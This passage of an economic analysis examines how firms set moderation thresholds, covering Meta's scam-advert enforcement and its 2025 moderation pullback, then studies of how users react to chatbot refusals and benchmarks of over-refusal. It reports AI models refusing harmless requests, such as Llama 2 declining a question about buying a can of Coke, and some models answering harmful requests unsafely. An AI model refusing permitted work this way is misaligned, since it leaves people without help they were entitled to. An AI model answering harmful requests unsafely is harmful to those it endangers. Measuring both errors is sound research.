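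The ratio of 19 to 1 is inferred from the 95% threshold, and Meta has not disclosed such a figure. It holds only if the software's scores were accurate and Meta chose the threshold to minimise its own costs, and neither is certain. Suppose that half the advertisers in the training data were fraudsters, compared with one in ten in reality. Elkan's correction would then turn a score of 95% into a probability of about 68%, and the implied ratio would be about 2 to 1. Managers might also have chosen 95% because it is a round number or because it kept lost revenue within a target. The alternative to a ban was often a surcharge, so the ratio is the extra cost to Meta of banning an honest advertiser rather than surcharging it, divided by the extra cost of surcharging a fraudster rather than banning it.

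The threshold still looks too high from society's point of view. If a wrongful ban does $10,000 of damage in total, 95% is the right threshold only if a missed fraudster does about $526 of damage. Even if the true probability of fraud at that threshold was 68%, the figure would be only about $4,700. In March 2025, American prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a single stock fraud that used Facebook and Instagram adverts. Most fraudsters steal far less, and Meta can remove individual adverts without banning the advertiser, but such a high threshold is justified only if the average fraudster does surprisingly little damage.

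### Fines, revenue and the limit on enforcement

Meta's staff estimated many of the costs that the two-share model treats as unknown.

| Item in the documents | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected fines over scam adverts | Up to $1 billion |
| Revenue from scam adverts with "higher legal risk" | $3.5 billion every six months |
| Revenue that one enforcement team could give up, first half of 2025 | 0.15%, or about $135 million |
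| Cost of verifying every advertiser's identity | About $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue |
| Possible cost of liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain | Up to $9.3 billion |

The adverts with higher legal risk included those that falsely claimed to represent a public figure or a well-known brand. Meta was earning more than $1 billion from them every eight weeks. According to a document from November 2024, this revenue would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement with regulators.

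If fines had been Meta's only cost, it would have had no financial reason to ban these advertisers. It did ban some, so it presumably expected other losses, such as users leaving or governments passing stricter laws. In 2025, Meta gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of its regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. An earlier decision suggests that it cared most about harm that could lose it business. In 2022, when it classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem, it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because the impersonations upset advertisers and public figures.

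Comparing total fines with total revenue also leaves out how much each extra ban would reduce the fines. If a regulator will impose a $1 billion fine whatever Meta does next, banning one more fraudster saves Meta nothing. A smaller fine charged per scam advert could affect the threshold much more.

The 0.15% limit applied to the team that vetted questionable advertisers. It included revenue lost when the team blocked "benign" adverts by mistake, so each mistake left less room for blocking scams. Even without mistakes, the $135 million limit was only about 4% of what Meta earned in six months from the scam adverts with higher legal risk. If the limit was strict, the team would have to stop when it reached that amount, even if the next ban would save the public much more than it cost Meta.

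Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's wider targets give this some support, because it planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a much larger change than 0.15%. But that share can fall without an equal loss of revenue, because when Meta removes a scam advert, another advertiser can take its place in the auction. The team's manager also told staff to be cautious because "We have specific revenue guardrails", so at least some employees probably treated the figure as a limit.

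Meta also disputes the 10.1% estimate. Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive", saying that it counted many legitimate adverts and that the true share was lower, but did not give a new figure. The comparison between fines and revenue doesn't depend on this estimate, because the $3.5 billion covers a narrower group of adverts.

Stone said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because people stopped reporting when nothing happened. Safety staff estimated in 2023 that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received each week about fraudsters messaging users. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that Google removed 415 million scam adverts in 2024, but a higher total could reflect stricter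 enforcement or more scams.

### Stricter enforcement where regulators were close

In October 2024, executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. According to one document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

The threat of large fines can change a firm's choice, as it did for Meta in Taiwan. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, reports that Taiwanese regulators demanded that Meta verify all advertisers and threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied. In 2025 it paid only about $590,000 in fines, for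 four violations.

Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam adverts fell by 96% and impersonation scam adverts by 94%. Verification probably caused only part of the drop, because Taiwan also scans adverts with its own AI system and runs a website where citizens can report fraud. Meta tested verification in places that required it and found that it immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29%.

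Some of the harm also moved abroad. When unverified advertisers could no longer reach people in Taiwan, Meta's system showed their adverts more often in the other countries they had chosen, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Raising h in one country can therefore make a firm stricter there while increasing the harm elsewhere.

In Japan, Meta feared a similar law and learned that regulators were checking its public database of adverts with keyword searches. Staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Stone pointed out that this also removed the adverts from the platforms. But Interaksyon reports that staff also wanted scams to be "not findable" by regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta could reduce its expected penalties by deleting the adverts regulators were most likely to see, which were not necessarily the most harmful. Japan did not introduce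 the rules Meta feared.

### The rise and fall of enforcement in China

China bans its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram but lets its companies advertise there to people abroad. Reuters reports that these companies spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this went on adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned material. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Late in 2024, after Zuckerberg became involved, Meta asked the team to pause and then disbanded it. By the middle of 2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

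Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, including in China. The rise may also reflect fraudsters learning to evade Meta's checks. Even so, the fall to 9% suggests that a lack of technology was not the main reason for the earlier 19%. At 2024 sales, the ten-percentage-point difference was worth about $1.8 billion a year to Meta.

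Meta sold most of its Chinese adverts through 11 large agencies and gave them a protection it called "mistake prevention". When its software flagged an advert from one of these agencies, the advert stayed up until a person reviewed it, and that review might take days or never happen. The software often shut down other advertisers' flagged adverts immediately. Meta thus accepted more under-blocking of the agencies' adverts to avoid over-blocking them.

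In May 2025, staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month, with more than three quarters of the spending coming from protected accounts. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million. Stone said these numbers were not final and Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

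Rob Leathern, who formerly led Meta's work on advertising integrity, suggested a simpler rule in an interview with Lazarus (2025), *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*. Meta could measure how often each agency's adverts break the rules and drop any agency that stays above a fixed rate. This would give agencies a reason to screen their clients, whom they know more about than Meta does.

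### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

The documents led to new lawsuits, but American courts have so far done little to raise Meta's share of the harm from scam adverts. Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026, alleging that Meta "knowingly facilitates and profits from billions of scam advertisements" (Wagner, 2026, *Santa Clara County is suing Meta over allegations it profited from scam*). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. It wants penalties for each violation, repayment of consumers, and the surrender of Meta's profits from the scams (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Surrendering those profits would reduce r, the revenue from harmful items, as well as raise h. Meta calls the suit unfounded.

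Meta can invoke Section 230 against victims and others who sue over the adverts. In March 2026 a California judge relied on it to dismiss a complaint by two financial advisers whose faces fraudsters had used to promote a stock. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* that the same judge refused to apply it in a related case because Meta's own AI tools had generated the offending images and text. The plaintiffs in that case still lost because federal securities law barred their claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. If other courts follow the judge's reasoning about AI tools, Meta could face greater legal exposure as more advertisers use them. In September, Meta was asking a federal appeals court to end another suit by defrauded users, arguing that its terms of service never promised "the impossible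 task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

European regulators pose a larger financial threat. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a provisional finding that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam adverts nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. That would be nearly ten times the fines Meta had expected.

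Meta has become stricter in at least one respect. In March, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. According to the leaked documents, Meta had considered verifying all advertisers but dropped the plan in 2025. Meta may have set the new target in response to legal pressure, but verified advertisers' share of revenue had already risen from 55% in 2024 to 70% in 2025.

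### Posts by people who pay nothing

Ordinary users pay Meta nothing, and wrongly removing a post usually costs the company only a little advertising revenue. Meta's share of the lost value should therefore be lower for posts than for adverts, so the two-share model predicts that Meta will remove posts on weaker evidence. The available figures are consistent with this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. If Meta's fraud scores were accurate, at most one in 20 of the advertisers banned under the 95% rule would be banned by mistake.

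This comparison doesn't prove that Meta favoured paying customers. Losing an account is worse than losing a post, so a planner would also want more certainty before banning an advertiser. Posts also do many kinds of harm, and an error rate of 20% could be reasonable for some of them.

Meta then chose to remove fewer posts. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that its filters would require "much higher confidence" before taking content down. Meta said the filters would focus on illegal material and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report the post. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

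The table combines figures from Meta with those reported in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 7.4 million (early 2024) | 3.4 million (early 2025) |
| Bullying posts removed | 7.9 million (early 2024) | 5.1 million (early 2025) |
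| Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | 0.06–0.07% (late 2024) | 0.09% (early 2025) |
| Share of removals that were mistakes | 10–20% (December 2024) | About 8–9% (mid-2026) |

Meta reported that it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the end of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By the next quarter, the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*. But a firm can halve its mistakes by halving its removals, without making its software more accurate. Social Media Today made a similar objection to how Meta presented the results.

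The share of removals that are mistakes is more informative, because it doesn't fall automatically when removals do. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put it at about one in ten worldwide. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* put it at about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram in mid-2026. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, but that figure would be tiny under almost any policy, since most posts are harmless and never come close to removal.

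A higher threshold can explain this improvement, but better software may also have contributed. Meta said in 2025 that it was switching off error-prone systems and using more signals to improve others. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, newer AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose by between 29% and 50% in early 2025, though from a very low level. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its efforts to reduce moderation mistakes. Bullying also increased. Later in 2025, Meta reported further increases in nudity, violent content and, on Facebook, bullying, but said these were largely due to changes in how reviewers labelled its samples.

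Meta says the prevalence of violating content otherwise stayed broadly the same. However, it relaxed its rules on hateful speech when it raised its thresholds. Hateful posts that the new rules permit no longer count as violations, so a stable rate doesn't show that people saw the same amount of hateful material. The looser rules may also explain part of the 54% fall in removals of hateful posts.

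Meta's enforcement against hate speech and bullying became weaker, but it still removed millions of posts in both categories. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) had warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including these two.

### Was the change to posts political?

Zuckerberg announced the new policy less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Trump's party had long accused social networks of censoring conservatives, so Meta may have wanted to please the new government rather than to correct a costly mistake. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had already said in December 2024 that "our error rates are too high", as quoted by The Post Millennial, a conservative news site. But Trump had won the election by then, so Clegg's statement doesn't rule out a political motive.

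Zuckerberg gave a different political explanation, saying that earlier governments and institutions had pressed Meta to remove too much. On this account, political pressure shaped the old thresholds rather than the new ones. Both explanations could be true if Meta adjusted its thresholds to suit whoever held power.

The pattern of removals is consistent with either a political motive or an effort to reduce mistakes. Between early 2024 and early 2025, removals fell by 54% for hateful posts, 35% for bullying and 16% for spam. A political motive would explain why the largest fall was in the most politically disputed category. But hateful speech is also harder for software to recognise than spam, so a company trying to reduce its mistakes might make the same cuts. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed the promise of fewer automated mistakes whatever the motive, and cited reports that Meta had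 been wrongly suppressing LGBTQ+ content.

Politics probably explains the timing of the announcement better than any change in demand from users or advertisers. The two-share model can treat political pressure as a cost, since a government raises b when it threatens a firm for removing posts and raises h when it threatens a firm for leaving them up. But officials may care more about who is speaking than about how much damage a post does, so their threats won't necessarily move the threshold closer to the planner's. Political pressure is a much weaker explanation for Meta's leniency on scam adverts. Regulators in several countries were asking for stricter enforcement, and Meta's staff repeatedly gave lost revenue as the reason for holding back.

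## Whether users, advertisers and investors make firms pay for either error

Meta's staff could calculate what banning an advertiser would cost because advertisers pay Meta directly. When a firm wrongly blocks people who pay nothing or a flat fee, or exposes them to harm, it loses revenue only if they react, for example by cancelling, spending less time on the service or moving to a rival. Measurements of some of these reactions give a rough idea of b, the firm's share of the value lost through over-blocking, and of the part of h, its share of harm, that comes from customers rather than courts.

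### How much people dislike refusals

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two AI models side by side and vote for the better one. The site is free, and visitors learn which models they compared only after voting, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). A model's reputation therefore can't influence the vote.

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these votes. A classifier labelled each answer as normal, an ethical refusal, a technical refusal (for example, because the model lacked live data), or a disclaimer, which expresses a reservation but still attempts the task.

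| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for the models involved, the length of their answers and how the other model responded. These adjusted gaps are larger than the raw ones, presumably because both models often refuse the same question, and a refusal fares better against another refusal than against an answer.

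Voters were slightly more tolerant of refusals when a request was plainly objectionable. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request and 7% when it didn't. The tool flagged only 30% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and Pasch suspects that many of those refusals were overcautious. But the tool has its own threshold and may miss dangerous requests, so the unflagged 70% isn't an estimate of over-refusal.

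A vote also records only what the person asking wanted. Someone who wants to harass a colleague will prefer the model that helps. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Them Down Easy!* by giving 480 people a motive for each question they put to a chatbot. A participant asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Across 3,840 ratings, participants preferred full answers whether their motive was harmless or harmful, and the motive made almost no difference. A user's dislike of a refusal is therefore poor evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

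Zheng and colleagues also compared ways of refusing and found that users responded best to "partial compliance", which gives general information without details that anyone could act on. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, but the nine AI models they examined rarely used it.

The partial answers in the experiment were deliberately vague and did not include a statement that the chatbot was refusing. To a nurse who needs an exact dose, a vague answer is as useless as a refusal, but it may annoy her less and make her less likely to leave. It can therefore lower b without reducing her loss, which gives the firm more reason to be too cautious. An answer that openly leaves out one dangerous step is better for her, because she knows what to look for elsewhere.

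People may prefer a false answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants a series of 18 responses from an AI system. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

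The refusals in this experiment cited missing or conflicting information rather than danger, so the results apply more directly to technical refusals than to safety refusals. One result is still relevant to safety, because firms may hope that refusing more often will earn them a reputation for care. Participants did not rate the answers of a system that sometimes refused as more accurate than those of a system that never did.

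### From dislike to lost revenue

Ratings and votes can show that people prefer one answer to another, but not how much money the difference is worth to the firm. A user may dislike every refusal she gets but keep her subscription because the chatbot writes good code for her. People can also complain without giving anything up, and participants in an experiment have to notice refusals they might ignore in ordinary use.

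Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gets closer to real behaviour. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer an almost identical one. Kireyev used this randomness to study public logs of conversations with 15 models, looking only at requests that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. The study measured whether the user sent another message after the first response.

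Kireyev could precisely measure how refusals affected whether users continued for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop was 13.4 points for the version released that November and 9.8 for the one released in January 2024.

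The effect also depends on who is asking. Refusals by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points among ordinary users of one site but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for riskier requests. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. The users who sent these messages counted as continuing, even though the refusal had not satisfied them.

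Users of a model called Koala were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but with Kireyev's adjustments the difference was only about 3 points and might be zero. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the response. A firm that relied on the unadjusted figure could badly overestimate the cost of refusing, and therefore b, and might set its threshold too high.

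A user who abandons a conversation costs the firm much less than one who cancels the service, and Kireyev did not measure cancellations. In the earlier example of a chatbot subscription, a mistaken refusal cost the user $1, and losing her cost the firm $200 in future profit. If a refusal makes 10 in every 100 users abandon the conversation, b depends on how many of those 10 cancel.

| Abandoned conversations that lead to a cancellation | Cost to the firm per refusal | b |
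|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $2.00 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.02 | 0.02 |

Kireyev's results are consistent with both the first firm, which has a strong reason to avoid over-refusal, and the last, which has almost none. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which a single failed exchange preceded about 45% of permanent departures. That figure doesn't settle which case holds, because it leaves out users who had a failed exchange and stayed.

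Most evidence on switching comes from surveys. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed chatbot users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the assistants they used, 82% used two or more and 53% used three or more. In 170 written comments about frustrations, the most common complaint was false answers (22%), followed by censorship (15%). The 26 users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, so enthusiasts make up a far larger share of the sample than of the public.

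People who use several assistants can easily leave one, but they have less reason to, because they can paste a refused question into another within seconds and keep both accounts. The refusal is then a small inconvenience to the user and does the firm almost no harm. It matters more when the user pays for only one assistant and is deciding which to keep. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a 25% price rise, 20% said they would switch to a competitor and 15% said they would stop using AI tools. These users were only stating intentions, and they were not asked how many refusals would have the same effect as a price rise.

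Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated how refusals affect market shares, using votes from the same comparison site that Pasch studied. They found that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones, which lets lower-quality open-source models compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same policy, some of that business could return to the proprietary models.

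This is evidence that strictness drives some requests elsewhere, but a firm may not regret losing them. If the users who leave are those most likely to cause harm, the firm also avoids lawsuits and bad publicity. Because visitors to the site pay nothing, the estimated market shares measure use rather than revenue.

### Whether users punish a platform for harmful posts

The best-known experiment on whether under-blocking drives users away by exposing them to abuse found that people used social media less when toxic content was hidden. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, removing about 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

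They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. At 2022 advertising prices, the missing adverts were worth about 70 cents per person over the six weeks, or $6 a year. To make up the difference, Facebook would have had to charge about 37% more for each remaining advert.

Toxic posts bring in revenue, so r is positive in the two-share model and the platform has a reason to be too lax. Some of the lost time went to competitors, as participants spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social networks, where the extension hid nothing.

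People may spend more time on a platform without valuing it more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment with 4,120 people and found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They also found some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read neutral ones. Participants may have clicked out of curiosity on something they would rather not have seen.

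Other experiments have cleaned up feeds without such losses. Northwestern University (2026) reports a trial with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky. Those whose feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly saw less toxic material and enjoyed the platform just as much. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that re-ranking the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of thousands of people reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 200,000 users in total, in which filtering offensive content did not change visits or participation.

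By contrast, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports that users viewed fewer posts in a large experiment that reduced their exposure to toxic content. The results may differ because of what replaces the toxic posts. A platform that designs a new ranking can choose something else that people want to read, while an extension that only deletes posts leaves them with whatever came next. If so, the revenue from toxic posts is partly a result of poor alternatives, and a platform could reduce that revenue by improving the alternatives.

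None of these trials found that milder feeds made people use a platform more. An earlier experiment did, but only for the victims of abuse. For *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) collected 6,000 tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Over the next three weeks, people who had received the reported tweets as replies spent about 10% more time on Twitter, or ten minutes a week. The people who posted the tweets did not become less active. On these figures, Twitter would gain advertising revenue by removing more abuse.

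The true effect is probably smaller than that estimate. Reporting raised the share of tweets that Twitter removed by 1.4 percentage points, and Twitter told Jiménez-Durán of other violations in a further 6.6% of cases. If about 8 in 100 reports led to a penalty, the victims in those cases would have had to more than double their time on Twitter to raise the average by 10%. Twitter didn't always disclose its penalties, however, so the share of reports that led to one may be higher.

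The effects found in both experiments could still be in the right direction. Abuse may drive away the person it targets while attracting other users, who outnumber the target when a post is popular. A platform that considers only time spent would then be more willing to protect people from direct attacks than to remove hateful posts about a group.

### Users cannot reward a threshold they cannot see

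Jiménez-Durán also tested whether people value stricter moderation. In a survey of 3,000 American Twitter users, half learned that Twitter acted against 3.6% of hateful tweets and half that it acted against 9.1%. Both figures were true, under different definitions of hateful. The participants then said how much they would have to be paid to give up social media for a week, knowing that some of them would really get such a deal. The average was about $34 in both groups.

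The participants' beliefs about Twitter were also far from the truth. The median participant thought that 33% of tweets were hateful, when the true figure was under 1%, and that Twitter acted against 36% of hateful tweets. A platform that moved its threshold a little would probably gain or lose few users, because most don't know where it is.

Users notice dramatic moderation decisions. ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) describes how new users flocked to Gab, a network popular with the far right, when larger platforms suspended Donald Trump. When Elon Musk bought Twitter and promised lighter moderation, other users left for Mastodon. Publicity therefore gives firms a reason to handle famous accounts carefully, but not the millions of decisions that get little publicity.

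Filtering can also hurt people without their noticing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts from some of 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Among those users, symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of random non-toxic content had no such effect. The users who saw fewer toxic posts also became lonelier, perhaps because the hidden posts included what their friends and political allies were arguing about. Yet they were no more likely than anyone else to report that their social media had changed.

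The researchers value this harm at about $158 per person. If filtering costs a platform the 70 cents of advertising lost in the earlier experiment, the platform would lose less than half a cent for each dollar of harm to its readers. This comparison is crude, because the two experiments covered different people and platforms, and the $158 leaves out benefits to others, such as fewer hate crimes. The mental health finding is also surprising enough that it needs to be replicated. But if these results are even roughly right, b is close to zero for this kind of over-blocking.

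### Advertisers and investors

Advertisers are the paying customers of most social networks, and many say they don't want their adverts beside hateful posts. Their reaction to Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 suggests the financial penalty can be large but brief. The average price of a thousand advert views on the platform fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024, according to figures that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite.

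Revenue depends on how many ads are sold as well as their price, so the recovery in prices doesn't show that advertisers came back in the same numbers. The fall may also have had other causes, such as the upheaval at the company. Still, a lasting withdrawal by advertisers would normally have kept prices down.

Advertisers can react only to what they know about, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues mention research that found companies were unaware of misinformation near their own adverts. A platform can also protect advertisers without removing anything, by showing fewer adverts to people who read or write hateful posts. For this reason, ProMarket's article summarising Jiménez-Durán's research argues that platforms moderate mainly to keep users engaged, and that pressure from advertisers and regulators matters less. That seems right for ordinary rude or hateful posts, but it fits less well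 with Meta's handling of scam adverts, where staff prioritised impersonations that upset major brands.

Share prices are unlikely to reveal much about either error. Economists estimate how investors react to news with event studies, which compare a company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movement that day. The method can detect only large effects. If the share price of a $1.5 trillion company often moves by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, the company's value routinely changes by $30 billion. The effect of a $1 billion fine, the most that Meta's staff expected over scam adverts, would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

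Event studies would also tend to miss over-blocking altogether, because they measure how share prices move around a dated event, such as news of a lawsuit over a death, and customers who tire of refusals leave gradually. Adding a fall in the share price to fines and lost sales would count the same loss twice, since investors sell because they expect those costs.

### Which error each customer notices

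AI companies generally learn more from customers about over-blocking than about under-blocking, because users see every refusal, but a stranger harmed by an answer may not know a chatbot was involved. On a social network, neither error is obvious to individual users, but the firm can test a stricter filter on some of them and see within weeks how many advert views it loses. The test won't measure crimes prevented or harm to people outside the platform.

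How much the firm pays for what customers notice depends on who they are.

| Customer | Reaction to over-blocking | Reaction to under-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot user | Notices, but brings in little revenue | Has little revenue to withdraw |
| Chatbot subscriber | Notices, and may cancel | May cancel if harmed personally |
| Business buyer | Can count refusals before signing a contract | May leave if its own customers or reputation suffer |
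| Social network reader | Rarely knows what is missing | May read more, unless personally attacked |
| Advertiser | Objects when the firm blocks its own adverts | Rarely knows, and may return after a scandal |

Free users probably give a chatbot company the least reason to avoid over-refusal. If the company's future profit from a free user is $5 rather than $200, the middle case in the cancellation table gives a b of 0.005 instead of 0.2. A free user who will never subscribe or see an advert costs the company money, so losing her may increase its profit.

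Business buyers can measure over-blocking before they buy. A bank choosing a model for customer service can test several on thousands of its own questions and compare how many each refuses. One lost contract may be worth more than thousands of subscriptions. The bank also cares about harmful answers, because its name is on the service, but it will see refusals in its first test and may not see a rare harmful answer for months.

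Companies do seem to treat these groups differently. *Dual Standards* (2026) compared how ChatGPT and Gemini responded to sensitive statements on their consumer websites and through the interfaces sold to software developers. The websites were consistently stricter, and each moderated 18% of responses. A higher b for business customers would explain this, but so would a lower h, since developers often add their own filters and may take on some legal responsibility. The consumer sites also have to allow for children, who are unlikely to be among the developers.

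## How often AI models refuse harmless requests, by subject

Business buyers can count a model's refusals before signing a contract. Researchers do this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They count how many harmless requests a model declines when those requests resemble harmful ones. They also test it with harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

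### Harmless questions that look dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method with 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe questions change a few words of the safe ones, so that killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes killing a person. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions, including one about where to buy a can of Coke, and partly refused another 22%. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost no safe questions but complied with more unsafe ones than any other model tested. GPT-4 did well on both sets but refused 52% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. After this and other criticism, Meta dropped the standing instructions it had supplied with Llama 2, and full refusals of safe questions fell to 14%.

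Newer models soon answered nearly all the safe questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and kept those that a panel of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 harmless requests on ten subjects, and they added 600 harmful ones. Their most detailed results come from about 1,000 of the harmless requests that at least three large models had refused.

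Researchers choose benchmark requests to provoke mistaken refusals, so a 10% refusal rate on a benchmark does not mean that users see one refusal in every ten answers. Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of ordinary requests produces very few refusals. The rate also depends on how researchers select the requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected requests close to the boundary between what models answer and what they refuse, and found much higher refusal rates than on OR-Bench's general pool. Benchmarks are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating the value lost to over-refusal.

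Benchmarks also count every refusal of a "harmless" request as a mistake, but some of these refusals are right under the expected-cost rule. For example, a shopkeeper might ask which shoplifting methods to look out for. If 2% of the people who sent that message were thieves, and the costs were $1 and $99 as before, a planner would refuse it. A benchmark gives each request a single label, so it can't account for both shopkeepers and thieves sending the same message.

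### Both errors in recent models

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) measured both errors using newly generated requests that could not have been in the models' training data. It favoured requests on which models disagreed, so the rates in the table are higher than they would be in ordinary use. Companies have since replaced most of the models it tested.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
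|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | 32.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B (Alibaba) | 16.1% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3% | 30.1% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.4% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 0.0% | 44.5% |

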